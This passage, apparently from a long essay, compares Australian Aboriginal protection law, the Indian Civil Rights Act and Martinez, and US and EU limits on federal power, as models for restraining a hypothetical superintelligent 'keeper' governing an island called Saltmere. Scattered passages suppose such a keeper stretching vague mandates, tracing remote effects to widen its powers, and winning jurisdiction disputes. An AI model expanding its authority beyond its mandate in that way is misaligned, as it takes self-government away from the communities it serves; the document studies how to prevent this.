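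The National Museum of Australia's *Aborigines Protection Act* slightly overstates the board's new power when it says the board could remove any Indigenous child at any time and for any reason. The board had to hold an inquiry, and parents could appeal to a court. But the board decided whether its own inquiry was adequate, and parents could appeal only after they had lost the child. Parliament required a court's approval again in 1940, although in 1943 the board appears to have regained the power to admit children itself. The last of these provisions ended in 1969.

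In the Northern Territory, laws of 1910 and 1911 made the chief protector the legal guardian of Aboriginal children even if their parents were alive. Robinson's assistants were supposed to speak for Aboriginal people in court, and an advocate needs to know what a client wants, but a guardian can decide what is good for a ward and overrule the ward's wishes. The Aboriginal anthropologist Marcia Langton, in AAP's *Inquiry hears protection led to Indigenous decimation*, said that the Victorian law "made Aborigines wards of the state".

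### Who held the money and wrote the reports

Protectors also controlled money. In New South Wales the board could collect an apprentice's wages and spend them as it thought best for the child. Aunty Di Kerr told the Yoorrook Justice Commission that her grandmother, Martha Nevin, was born at Coranderrk and became a maid for its manager. At eighteen Nevin was sent to work in a wealthy suburb of Melbourne, with one day off a month and no wages. In Queensland, officials controlled workers' pay and savings for much of the twentieth century. The state agreed in 2019 to pay A$190 million to settle a class action over the missing money.

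A protector who holds people's savings has a reason to keep finding them incapable of managing money. They also have a harder time proving otherwise, because without access to their savings they can't easily move away, hire a lawyer or show that they can run a household.

The boards also assessed their own work. The Victorian Government's *The Archived History of Stolen Generations in Victoria* quotes the Victorian board's 1890 report, in which the board said it had placed 28 girls of mixed descent in service and they were "doing well". In 1900 the board said its system for training children who left the station schools was working "remarkably well". Of ten children transferred to the Department for Neglected Children that year, one went back to his parents and one died. In New South Wales, board members and people the board had authorised inspected the reserves and reported to the board.

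The 1837 committee had not wanted settlers' legislatures to control protection, because settlers were a party to the dispute. By 1915 the boards were themselves in disputes with parents over children and with workers over pay, but they still judged what was good for both groups.

### Bringing Them Home

In 1995 the federal attorney-general asked Australia's human rights commission to investigate the removal of Indigenous children. Ronald Wilson, a former High Court judge, led the inquiry with Mick Dodson, the commissioner responsible for Indigenous social justice. They held public and private hearings around the country and examined old laws and records. Of the 777 people and organisations that gave evidence or made submissions, 535 were Indigenous.

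According to the NSW Department of Education, the 1997 report *Bringing Them Home* concluded with confidence that between a tenth and a third of Indigenous children were taken by force from about 1910 to 1970. The range is wide because records were poor and practice differed from place to place.

Critics disputed the method and the number. The anthropologist Ron Brunton complained in 1998 that the inquiry had not tested witnesses' stories. In 2000 John Herron, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, told a Senate committee that the share was at most one in ten, and that even that included children removed for good reasons. In 2009 the historian Keith Windschuttle put the total at about 8,000 and said that most cases were ordinary child welfare. Robert Manne, who defended the report's main finding in *In Denial* (2001), also thought the lower figure of one in ten more likely. He relied on a 1994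 government survey in which about a tenth of Indigenous adults over 25 said they had been taken from their families as children. That share would mean more than 20,000 children.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as force. *Bringing Them Home* found that Victorian officials told families they would have to leave the stations and lose their rations if they refused to give up their children. The file of a parent who gave in might still record consent. The critics were right that some children were in danger and that nobody can count the rest exactly. But even one in ten is a very large share, and the 1915 Act is clear evidence that New South Wales wanted to remove children without proving neglect.

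Abolishing the special powers did not end removals. Victoria's 1957 law dropped its board's power to take children, but officials continued to remove them under general child welfare law. By 1974, Victoria had 323 Aboriginal children in out-of-home care, and by one estimate one Aboriginal child in six was a ward of the state.

On 13 February 2008, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd apologised to the Stolen Generations, as the removed children are known. By then, the federal government's new emergency programme to protect Aboriginal children had been running for nearly eight months.

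### The 2007 intervention

The Northern Territory's government had asked Rex Wild, a lawyer, and Pat Anderson, an Aboriginal health leader, to investigate child sexual abuse in Aboriginal communities. Their report, *Little Children are Sacred* (2007), found that abuse was serious, widespread and often unreported. The first of its 97 recommendations was that governments treat the problem as urgent and consult Aboriginal people when designing a response.

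John Howard's federal government announced the Northern Territory Emergency Response on 21 June 2007, six days after the report came out. Parliament passed several hundred pages of legislation in August. It applied to Aboriginal land, town camps and other communities, and the whole package included:

- more police, and health checks for children
- bans on alcohol and pornography
- "income management", which reserved half of residents' welfare payments for essentials such as food and rent
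- compulsory five-year federal leases over townships
- an end to the permits that outsiders had needed to enter the public areas of larger communities
- limits on how far judges could consider customary law in bail and sentencing
- government managers for communities, and licences for their shops
- the closure of a long-running job scheme, which moved its workers onto ordinary welfare payments that the government could manage

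The police and health checks were obviously connected to child abuse. The government could also make a case for other measures, since drinking fuels violence and money spent on alcohol doesn't feed a child. It said that leases would speed up housing repairs and that abuse would be harder to hide in open communities. But the leases, permits and job scheme involved long-standing arguments about land and welfare. Anderson said the government's response was unrelated to what she and Wild had recommended.

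The government imposed income management on whole communities without requiring evidence of neglect. Even a pensioner with no children at home lost control of half her payments if she lived in one of them. In 1915, by contrast, the New South Wales board had at least needed to consider each child.

The measures could have been challenged under the Racial Discrimination Act 1975. Parliament declared them "special measures", which the Act permits because they help a disadvantaged group, and also suspended the relevant part of the Act. The suspension suggests that the government was not sure the declaration would hold up. Parliament needed only an ordinary vote to remove the main legal protection Aboriginal people had against the government acting as their protector.

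Aboriginal people disagreed about the intervention. Langton, who later sharply criticised the old protection laws, defended it in a 2008 essay because she thought women and children could not wait for a better policy. Bess Price, a Warlpiri woman from Yuendumu, also supported it. Barbara Shaw, who lived in an Alice Springs town camp, campaigned against it. Some opponents compared income management to the days of rations. Galarrwuy Yunupingu, a prominent land rights leader, backed the intervention in 2007 but later withdrew his support.

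Pretext, or at least opportunism, played a large part in some of the Northern Territory intervention. Ministers who already wanted to change land tenure and welfare used an emergency to do it. But the abuse and the appeals for help were real, and many of the officials who ran the programme sincerely meant to protect children.

### What the evaluations found

A review board led by Peter Yu, an Aboriginal leader from Western Australia, reported in 2008 that people welcomed the extra police but felt deep hurt at being singled out by race. It recommended making income management voluntary for most people and restoring the Racial Discrimination Act. The government restored the Act at the end of 2010. To make income management look less discriminatory, it expanded the scheme to certain groups of welfare recipients across the whole Territory, whatever their race. About nine in ten of those affected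 were still Indigenous.

In a survey for the government's 2011 evaluation, nearly three-quarters of more than 1,300 residents said their community was safer than it had been three years earlier. The survey cannot separate the effect of the police from that of the leases or income management. It also provides little evidence about child abuse itself. Reports of abuse and neglect rose after 2007, but that may be only because more people were looking for it.

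The evidence on income management is better. Bray, Gray, Hand and Katz, who evaluated the later version for the government in 2014, found no substantial evidence that it had met its main aims, such as changing how people spent their money. They thought it had made many people more dependent on welfare. Other researchers used the original scheme's staggered introduction across communities to study its effects. Cobb-Clark and colleagues found that school attendance fell in the first few months and then returned to its earlier level. Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2022) found that babies exposed to the scheme before birth had lower birth weights, possibly because the change disrupted families' finances.

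The old boards praised their own work in annual reports, whereas the Commonwealth government paid outsiders to check its work and published their findings. That was an improvement, but income management continued anyway after the 2014 evaluation. Independent evaluation can restrain a protector only if someone has the power to act on the findings.

### After the law expired

In 2012 Parliament replaced the emergency legislation with the Stronger Futures in the Northern Territory Act, which kept the alcohol bans and shop licences for ten years. When the Act expired in July 2022, the federal alcohol bans ended in hundreds of communities and town camps. Income management continued because it was in a separate social security law with no expiry date.

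The Territory's government refused to continue the bans automatically, so communities that wanted to stay dry had to opt in. Natasha Fyles, the chief minister, described the bans as race-based. Aboriginal health organisations had warned before the bans expired that switching to an opt-in system was dangerous and that communities needed more time. Many communities had chosen to ban alcohol under Territory law well before 2007, so support for restrictions did not come only from Canberra. Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, a Warlpiri senator and Bess Price's daughter, criticised the end of the bans in her first speech to the Senate that month.

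Over the following months, residents of Alice Springs reported more drunkenness, break-ins and domestic violence. Assaults in the town rose by more than a third in 2022, according to police figures. The health services' warning looked well founded, although the figures include months before the bans ended and alcohol was not the town's only problem.

In January 2023 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced new limits on takeaway alcohol in Alice Springs. The next month the Northern Territory government restored alcohol bans in communities and town camps. Reported domestic violence fell over the following months. Other problems continued, and in March 2024 the Territory imposed a night-time curfew on under-18s in the centre of Alice Springs.

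Unlike the federal bans, the restored ones allow a community to end its ban if it draws up an alcohol management plan that at least 60% of residents support and an official approves. Bans now stay in place by default, whereas in 2022 communities had to organise to keep them. This is much safer for a resident who is afraid of a violent drinker at home. Residents also have a say over the ban, which nobody in the affected communities had in 2007.

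## The Indian Civil Rights Act, a floor with a narrow remedy

The US Congress has almost unlimited legal power over American Indian tribes. But when it imposed a list of individual rights on tribal governments in 1968, the only express way it gave outsiders to enforce them was for a federal court to free someone a tribe was holding unlawfully. Congress has since added to the list, but the remedy has stayed roughly the same.

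### Governments older than the Constitution

Tribes governed themselves long before the United States existed. Under the doctrine of tribal sovereignty, they keep the powers of self-government that Congress has not taken away. They can make their own laws on membership, inheritance and family life, and enforce them in their own courts.

The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, does not bind tribal governments. In 1892 a Cherokee court sentenced a man named Talton to hang for murdering another Cherokee. He asked a federal court to free him, arguing in part that the five-member grand jury that charged him was too small under the Fifth Amendment. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Talton v. Mayes* (1896) because the amendment limited powers that the Constitution had created, and the Cherokee nation's powers were older. At the time, the amendment did not bind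 the states either. Lower courts later extended this reasoning to other rights. In 1959, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to a Navajo ban on peyote, a cactus that members of the Native American Church use in worship.

But the justices also said in *Talton* that tribal powers were subject to the supreme authority of Congress. Similarly, the keeper could end Saltmere's right to govern itself even if that right did not come from the keeper.

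### A long list and one remedy

A Senate subcommittee began looking into tribal government in 1961. An early bill would have applied every constitutional limit on the federal government to the tribes. After criticism at the hearings, Congress chose a more selective list. Under the *Indian Civil Rights Act* (1968), no tribal government may:

- restrict speech, the press, peaceful assembly or the free exercise of religion
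- carry out unreasonable searches, or take private property for public use without fair payment
- try someone twice for the same offence, make defendants testify against themselves, or deny them a speedy public trial
- refuse a jury of at least six to anyone who asks for one and could go to prison
- inflict cruel and unusual punishments, or (in the original version) impose more than six months in prison or a $500 fine for one offence
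- deny anyone the equal protection of its laws, or take away liberty or property without due process
- punish people under retroactive criminal laws, or pass a law that declares someone guilty without trial

Congress left out a ban on established religion, which would have caused trouble for some of New Mexico's Pueblos, where religion and government are closely connected. It also left out the rights to a jury in civil cases, to a free lawyer for poor defendants, and to the grand jury that Talton had wanted.

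These protections are more than a minimal floor, since "equal protection" alone could reach almost any law that treats two groups differently. But the remedy was narrow. The Act let anyone detained by a tribe seek habeas corpus, a court order that requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner.

Congress had considered much stronger remedies. One bill would have let federal courts retry tribal criminal cases. Another would have required the attorney general to investigate Indians' complaints and sue on their behalf, and a third would have let the Interior Department order tribes to correct violations. A representative of the Crow Tribe objected that any member unhappy with the tribal council could bring on "a multitude of investigations". Congress dropped all three. Its inquiries had found the worst abuses in criminal justice, and habeas corpus at least dealt with those.

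The same remedy would suit a ban on torture fairly well, because torturers usually have to detain their victims. If Saltmere's keeper could only release prisoners, it could still have rescued the suspected thief, but it could not have closed the tavern or taught a class.

### The Martinez case

Santa Clara Pueblo is a tribe in northern New Mexico that had about 1,200 members living on its reservation in the 1970s. In 1939 its council adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but excluded the children of women who did. The rule also barred those women's husbands from joining.

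Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941 and raised their children on the reservation. Her daughter Audrey spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, and took part in Pueblo life. But the children could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. If their mother died, they would have no right to stay on the reservation or inherit her home. After failing to persuade the Pueblo to change the rule, mother and daughter sued in federal court, arguing that it denied them equal protection.

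The trial judge accepted that Audrey was, for all practical purposes, culturally Santa Claran. He still ruled for the Pueblo because its people would have to live with the decision, and he warned that overriding them could "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court reversed his decision, reasoning that a rule based on sex needed a very strong justification and that the Pueblo's rule was recent and identified poorly who belonged.

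In May 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo by seven votes to one, without deciding whether the membership rule was discriminatory. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had made his name as a lawyer fighting racial segregation, wrote the opinion. He first held that the tribe was immune from suit because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. The Pueblo's governor had no such immunity, so Marshall had to decide whether the Act implied a right to sue him.

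Courts had often inferred a right to sue from civil rights laws that did not mention one. Marshall declined to do so here because Congress had two aims, protecting individuals and strengthening tribal self-government, and a federal lawsuit would serve the first at the expense of the second. Congress had also considered and rejected wider remedies. Tribal courts could enforce the Act, and they were likely to understand tribal custom better than federal judges would. If tribal courts failed to enforce it, Congress could still authorise lawsuits explicitly.

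Justice Byron White dissented. He thought that a right normally implies some way to enforce it, and many of the listed rights, such as payment for seized property, seldom involve anyone in detention. At Santa Clara the council that made the laws also judged disputes about them, so Martinez would have had to take her complaint to the body she was complaining about. White also quoted Emily Schuler, who came to the Senate hearings with a former governor of another Pueblo, Isleta, and testified that governors sometimes "get power hungry, and then the people have no rights at all".

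White's argument is stronger on Martinez's own situation. Marshall was also somewhat optimistic about tribal courts in general, since only 117 of 287 tribal governments had working courts in 1976. But his reading of what Congress wanted is convincing, and it gives a useful rule for keeping a protector's mandate small, which is that the protector can intervene only where the law mentions a power to do so. Under the opposite rule, courts could turn every vague right into a new power.

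That had already begun to happen. Wilson (2022), in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, writes that lower federal courts had been gradually extending their reach over tribal affairs, and that the ruling reversed much of this. In June 1978, in *Stands over Bull v. Crow Tribe of Indians of Montana*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew an opinion it had issued in May and dismissed the part of the appeal that concerned the tribal defendants. Wilson concludes that *Martinez* "essentially gutted" the Act. This slightly overstates the effect, because the Act still binds tribal courts and prisoners can still turn to federal courts, but it is close to the truth for someone in Martinez's position.

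Even a narrow remedy can widen if judges stretch the word that limits it. In *Poodry v. Tonawanda Band of Seneca Indians* (1996), a federal appeals court held that permanent banishment was severe enough to count as detention. Five people banished by tribal leaders could therefore seek habeas corpus, though they were not in jail. In *Jeffredo v. Macarro* (2010), another appeals court refused to treat the loss of tribal membership as detention. The meaning of "detention" has thus begun to widen slightly, much as that of "torture" did on Saltmere, but the word's ordinary meaning has made it harder to stretch than "equal protection" would have been.

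### What became of the rule

The Pueblo eventually changed the rule itself. *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members voted overwhelmingly for a new policy and that the governor left the details to the council. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Membership; Regulation of Non-Members* (2025) records that the council repealed the 1939 ordinance on 18 December 2014.

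Children born since then can become members through either parent, if the council approves. Those born earlier to one member parent have to apply. The form asks how well they speak Tewa and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. Successful applicants first become conditional members, who can use health and education services but cannot vote. The council can also admit people who have died, so that their descendants can qualify.

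Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Membership; Regulation of Non-Members* (2026), which includes changes made in November 2025, the council need not give reasons for its decisions on these applications, and courts still cannot review them.

Defenders of the 1978 ruling can fairly point out that the Pueblo ended the discrimination without a federal order, and that a reform its members voted for is less likely to provoke resentment. But the reform came 36 years after the ruling and 75 years after the ordinance. In that time, children whom the Pueblo had excluded grew up and had children of their own. No one can know whether more outside pressure would have led the Pueblo to change sooner or to defend the rule more stubbornly.

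### More power in exchange for more rights

Congress has added to the rights while keeping the remedy narrow. It has added rights mostly by offering tribes more power in criminal cases if they protect defendants better. The table draws on the United States Code's *Constitutional Rights of Indians* (2023).

| Year | What tribal courts could now do | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Impose up to one year in prison and a $5,000 fine per offence | None |
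| 2010 | Impose up to three years per offence and nine in total, for repeat offenders or more serious crimes | Free lawyers for poor defendants, legally trained judges, published laws and recorded trials |
| 2013 | Try non-Indians for domestic violence, dating violence and breaches of protection orders | The 2010 protections whenever prison is possible, and juries that do not systematically exclude non-Indians |
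| 2022 | Try non-Indians for further crimes, including sexual violence, child violence, stalking and sex trafficking | The 2013 protections apply to these crimes too |

Tribes choose whether to use the powers added in 2010 and 2013. A tribe that never sends anyone to prison for more than a year, and does not try non-Indians, can keep its own procedures. The Aboriginal communities under the 2007 intervention had no such choice.

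But the offer is less generous than it looks, because Congress was returning, with conditions, powers that the federal government had taken away. The low limit on sentences came from the 1968 Act itself. Tribes needed permission to try outsiders because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe*, two months before *Martinez*, that they had no power to do so. Tribes also had urgent reasons to accept. Congress found in 2022 that more than four in five American Indian and Alaska Native women had experienced violence. A keeper could use the same method on Saltmere by first banning the islanders from jailing violent visitors, then offering to lift the ban if they set up courts it liked better.

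One of the conditions is also open-ended. Tribes trying non-Indians must provide "all other rights" that the Constitution requires for Congress to recognise their power to do so, and federal judges could add to those rights without another vote in Congress. But the 2022 law protects tribal courts by generally requiring convicted defendants to exhaust their remedies there before a federal court can grant habeas corpus.

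### Wrongs that outsiders may not be entitled to correct

Political philosophers discuss cases like Martinez's as a problem of minorities within minorities. A group may need protection from the surrounding majority, while some of its members need protection from the group.

Susan Moller Okin argued for the second kind of protection in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). In her view, many cultures are largely concerned with controlling women, and much of this control happens at home, where outsiders do not see it. Granting a group special rights can strengthen the men who lead it, so Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over those rights. Her critics replied that she treated minority cultures as unusually sexist and their women as victims who did not understand their own interests. The debates over sati showed that people can easily argue about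 women without consulting them. Martinez avoided part of this problem because she brought the complaint herself.

In Kukathas's archipelago, outsiders don't interfere even in bad communities, so her remedy would be to leave hers. He thinks a group's authority over its members depends on their willingness to stay.

Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), discussed the Pueblo's case and separated the question of whether a community has violated its members' rights from the question of whether outsiders may force it to stop. He thought the membership rule was unjust, but he compared tribes to foreign countries. Most people think it would be wrong to invade a country because its citizenship law discriminates against women, and Kymlicka saw no obvious reason why a government should have more freedom to coerce a nation it had absorbed, often by conquest. He thought outsiders could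 still criticise the rule and support reformers within the tribe.

He allowed force against gross and systematic abuses such as slavery, genocide or mass torture. For less extreme cases, he considered how serious the violation was, how widely members accepted the restriction and whether dissenters could leave. This threshold is too high for Saltmere's floor, which also covers the beating of a single suspect. But the threshold reflects the damage done by armed intervention, and a keeper that could stop a beating without hurting anyone might be justified in acting in less severe cases. The second question would still matter, because even a painless intervention can take away a community's power to govern itself.

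Ayelet Shachar, in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), proposed dividing authority within a single area of law between a group and the state, rather than either leaving the group alone or overruling it. In family law, a religious court might decide whether a couple is married while a state court divides their property. Members could turn to the other authority at set points if the first failed them, which would give both authorities a reason to treat them better.

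In Santa Clara, her approach might have let the Pueblo decide whether Audrey was a member while another court decided whether she could keep her mother's house. That would have dealt with the most urgent harm without forcing the Pueblo to redefine its membership. But the two decisions may be hard to separate. The house stood on communal land, and a small tribe could reasonably say that deciding who lives there is part of deciding who belongs. Somebody also has to decide where one authority ends and the other begins, and a superintelligent keeper would probably win most arguments about that.

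### Whether leaving is a real remedy

Leaving could not have solved Audrey Martinez's problem, because she wanted to stay where she had grown up and the rule might have forced her to leave. A right of exit helps people whose community holds them against their will, but not those it pushes out.

Members of Santa Clara Pueblo can move away and still belong to the tribe, as about 150 had done by the 1970s. Giving up membership is a much bigger step. A member must appear before the council, which questions them to make sure they understand the consequences and then votes on whether to let them go. If the council agrees, they have 30 days to leave their home on Pueblo land, and they can never rejoin or apply to live there as a non-member. The questioning is sensible, since nobody should give up so much by mistake, but the penalties make it very hard for someone to try life outside the tribe and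 then change their mind.

Other communities make leaving harder. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony in Canada for joining another church asked for a share of its property. Hutterites own everything in common, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that the men were entitled to nothing, despite their years of work. Kukathas replies to such examples that a choice can be free even when it means a heavy loss. That is true in a sense, but a penniless farmer who knows no other life will put up with a great deal before leaving, so the threat of exit does little to restrain his leaders.

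Okin made a related point in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). Girls in strict communities often receive less education than boys and marry younger, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. Some cannot imagine wanting to leave. A keeper could make leaving easier by offering everyone who leaves a house and an income, but those would not replace a language that only a thousand or so other people speak.

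The option to leave protects children least. At Santa Clara, nobody under eighteen can give up membership, and parents cannot do it for them. The rule is reasonable, because a child should not lose a homeland by signing a form at ten. But even without such a rule, small children live where adults take them. Habeas corpus does not help most of them either, since a child who suffers at home is not being detained by order of a tribe. To protect them, as UniGov's child-rearing laws do, a keeper would have to enter homes, which limiting the remedy to detention was meant to prevent.

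## Lists of powers and lists of prohibitions in federal constitutions

Congress is supposed to have much less power over the fifty states than it has over tribes. The US Constitution lists what Congress may do, such as run a post office and regulate trade between states, and leaves everything else to the states or the people. It also has a shorter list of things that no state may do, even if its voters want it to.

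A keeper could be limited by a list of its powers or by a list of acts that communities may not commit, which would leave them free to do anything else. On Saltmere, a keeper with the power "to prevent torture" could close the tavern as a precaution, but a keeper that could only stop people from torturing could not, because selling beer is not torture.

### How the commerce power grew

The US Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce "among the several States", and the Supreme Court at first read this narrowly. In 1895 it held that federal competition law did not apply to a combination that controlled about 98% of the country's sugar refining, because manufacturing comes before commerce and is not part of it. In 1935 it struck down federal rules on wages and hours at a local poultry business because wages and hours there affected interstate commerce only indirectly. The justices feared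 that federal power would have virtually no limit if indirect effects were enough to justify regulation.

Two years later, during the Great Depression, the Court gave up that distinction. It upheld a law protecting steelworkers' unions and said that the reach of the commerce power was a question of degree. The Court took this furthest in a 1942 case about a small farm. Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, an edited text of the ruling, explains that Roscoe Filburn of Ohio was allowed to grow 11.1 acres of wheat under a federal scheme to keep prices up by limiting supply. He sowed 23 acres and owed a penalty of $117.11. Filburn objected that Congress had no power over wheat he grew for use on his own farm. The Court replied that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy any, which lowers demand, and that all such farms together affected the national price even though one farm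 alone did not.

This reasoning is sound economics, but it applies to almost anything people do for themselves instead of paying for it. The commerce power grew because judges began asking whether an activity affected commerce rather than whether it was commerce.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to have a gun near a school. The case began when a student carried a pistol into his high school in San Antonio. Government lawyers argued that guns in schools lead to violence, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel. They also argued that guns disrupt lessons, and that badly taught pupils become less productive workers. Five of the nine justices rejected this reasoning because it would also let Congress regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, which affect productivity too. They did not overrule *Wickard*, reasoning that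 growing wheat is an economic activity and carrying a gun to school is not.

The majority objected that a power resting on such a long chain of inferences would have no limit. It did not claim that the government's inferences were false, and none of them was silly. Congress soon passed the law again, adding a few words that limited it to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. Most guns have crossed a state line at some point, so the new version covers nearly the same conduct. Root (2026) reports in *On Marijuana and Guns, Clarence Thomas Still Wants To Limit Federal Power* that Justice Thomas challenged this kind of drafting in June 2026, but that no other justice joined him.

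The next big case, in 2005, concerned marijuana. California allowed patients to grow the drug for medical use, and Diane Monson had six plants at home. Federal agents destroyed them after a three-hour standoff with county officials, who had found that she was obeying state law. According to Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich, 545 U.S. 1 (2005)*, six justices sided with the federal government. They reasoned that home-grown marijuana, like Filburn's wheat, affects a national market, and that some of it might be sold illegally. They needed to find only that Congress had a rational basis for believing this, not that it really happened. They said *Lopez* was different because the school gun law stood alone, whereas the marijuana ban was part of a comprehensive scheme for controlling drugs.

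Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained in dissent that this gave Congress a reason to legislate as broadly as possible. The Court had struck down a narrow law about guns in schools but upheld a drug law because it was sweeping. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court Should Hear Case Seeking to Overturn Gonzales v. Raich* (2025) contrasts two bans that show how far the power had grown. Congress needed a constitutional amendment, ratified in 1919, to ban alcohol made and sold within a single state, but it banned marijuana in 1970 with an ordinary law.

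In 2012 the Court found another limit. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. The government argued that nearly everyone needs medical care eventually, and that uninsured people pass their costs on to others. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the Constitution gave Congress the power "to regulate commerce, not to compel it" (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2012). Everyone also needs food and transport, he wrote, but Congress may not order people to buy particular products. Four other justices agreed on this point, while the remaining four thought the line between acting and doing nothing had no basis in earlier cases.

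Roberts then joined those four to uphold the penalty as a tax. People who refused to buy insurance therefore still owed the same money, but under a different power on the list. A list of powers limits a government only as much as its broadest power does, and the power to tax is very broad. In October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a challenge to a federal ban on distilling spirits at home, which dates from the 1860s and is meant to prevent tax evasion. According to AP's *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*, the challengers say the government's reasoning would also let Congress ban cooking, gardening and remote work in private homes. The government replies that the distilling ban followed long experience of tax evasion, and that those hypothetical bans would have no such history behind them.

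A list of powers would restrain a superintelligent keeper even less than it restrains human lawmakers. In 1935 Justice Benjamin Cardozo borrowed another judge's image of society as "an elastic medium which transmits all tremors", so that the only question is their size. Human lawmakers can seldom trace a small effect across a country, and judges can doubt them when they try. A keeper might accurately trace thousands of such effects. If its mandate covered whatever affects torture, it could probably show that Saltmere's beer, school hours and marriage customs all affect it.

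### Conferred powers in the European Union

The European Union also relies on a list of powers. Under the principle of conferral, it may act only where its member states have given it authority in the treaties. One of its widest powers is the internal-market clause, now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. Most national laws affect trade to some degree, so the clause could reach almost as far as the US Commerce Clause. EU lawyers call the resulting growth in the EU's power "competence creep".

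In 1998 the EU used the clause to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany, which had voted against the ban, went to the EU's Court of Justice, and in October 2000 the judges annulled it. They said the clause gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law had to remove real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and a difference between national rules was not enough. A ban on advertising in cinemas, or on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, did not help anyone trade across borders. The treaty also ruled out harmonising national laws simply to protect health.

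The judges had said that a narrower ban might be lawful, for example one covering magazines that circulate between countries. In 2003 the EU banned tobacco advertising in the press, on radio and online, and the Court upheld the ban in 2006. In 2016 it upheld a ban on menthol cigarettes under the same clause. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has called the case law a "drafting guide" because it shows lawmakers which words will get a proposal through. That description is a little harsh, since the EU did have to leave advertising on posters and in cinemas to its members. But Congress also reworded its law after *Lopez*, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at finding wording that courts would accept.

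The treaties add a second test, subsidiarity. Where the EU shares a power with its members, it may act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better. Since 2009 national parliaments have helped to enforce this test. Each has two votes and eight weeks to object to a proposal. Objections that reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on policing and criminal justice, trigger a "yellow card". The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must then review the proposal, but may keep it unchanged if it gives reasons.

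By November 2025 national parliaments had triggered three yellow cards in sixteen years, according to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025):

- In 2012 they objected to a proposal on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it.
- In 2013 they objected to a European public prosecutor. Twenty member states went ahead without the others in 2017.
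- In 2016, fourteen objections from eleven countries met a proposal on workers posted abroad. The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018.

The stronger "orange card", which needs a majority of the votes, has never been used. Two disputes under this system reached the Court of Justice, which found no breach in either.

National parliaments are still interested in EU law and sent the Commission 453 opinions in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025*. But most opinions are comments. Only 14 of the 252 that the Commission received in 2024 were formal objections on subsidiarity, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). The European Parliament attributes the small number of objections to a cumbersome procedure and short deadlines,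 though it could also mean that the EU rarely oversteps. The European Parliament also found little evidence that objections lead the Commission to change its proposals much. A conference of national parliaments' committees has asked for a ten-week deadline and a lower threshold. The Commission opposes lowering the threshold and says it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

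Subsidiarity would restrain a superintelligent keeper even less, because it assigns each job to whoever can do it better. That would nearly always be the keeper, whether the job was catching torturers or running Saltmere's dairy. A community that wants to keep running its dairy needs a limit that holds even when the central authority is more competent.

### Named acts and open standards

Article I, section 10 of the US Constitution contains the original list of things that states may not do. Some are acts that anyone could recognise, such as coining money and granting titles of nobility. These bans mean much the same today as they did in the 1780s. No state mints coins or grants titles, and judges have had little reason to argue about what the bans cover.

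The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, set a standard instead. It forbids states to take away anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". This reads most naturally as a demand for fair procedure, such as a trial before prison. But in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day and sixty a week. Five justices held that the law interfered with a liberty to make contracts, which the amendment does not mention. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected in dissent that the majority was reading an economic theory into the Constitution.

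The Court abandoned that approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women, but it kept expanding due process in other ways. Starting in the 1920s, it ruled, one right at a time, that most protections in the Bill of Rights were part of due process and therefore bound the states as well as the federal government. Lawyers call this incorporation. Freedom of speech came early, most of the rights of criminal defendants followed in the 1960s, and the right to keep a gun came in 2010. States still do not have to provide the grand jury that Talton wanted. The justices also found unlisted rights in the clause, to contraception in 1965 and to abortion in 1973, though they withdrew the right to abortion in 2022.

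As a result, federal judges can now rule on matters that *Lopez* might seem to have left to the states. NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 21* (2026) notes that the Court will decide whether the Second and Fourteenth Amendments protect a right to own AR-15 rifles, which Connecticut and an Illinois county have banned. *Lopez* kept Congress from regulating guns in one respect, but incorporation lets the Court strike down some state gun laws. Communities can therefore lose control of a subject through the list of prohibitions even if the list of powers left it to them.

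These examples support the hypothesis that bans on observable acts keep their scope while bans that set standards grow. But the ban on titles of nobility is a weak test, because hardly any state has wanted to grant them. A fairer test is a ban on something states badly wanted to do.

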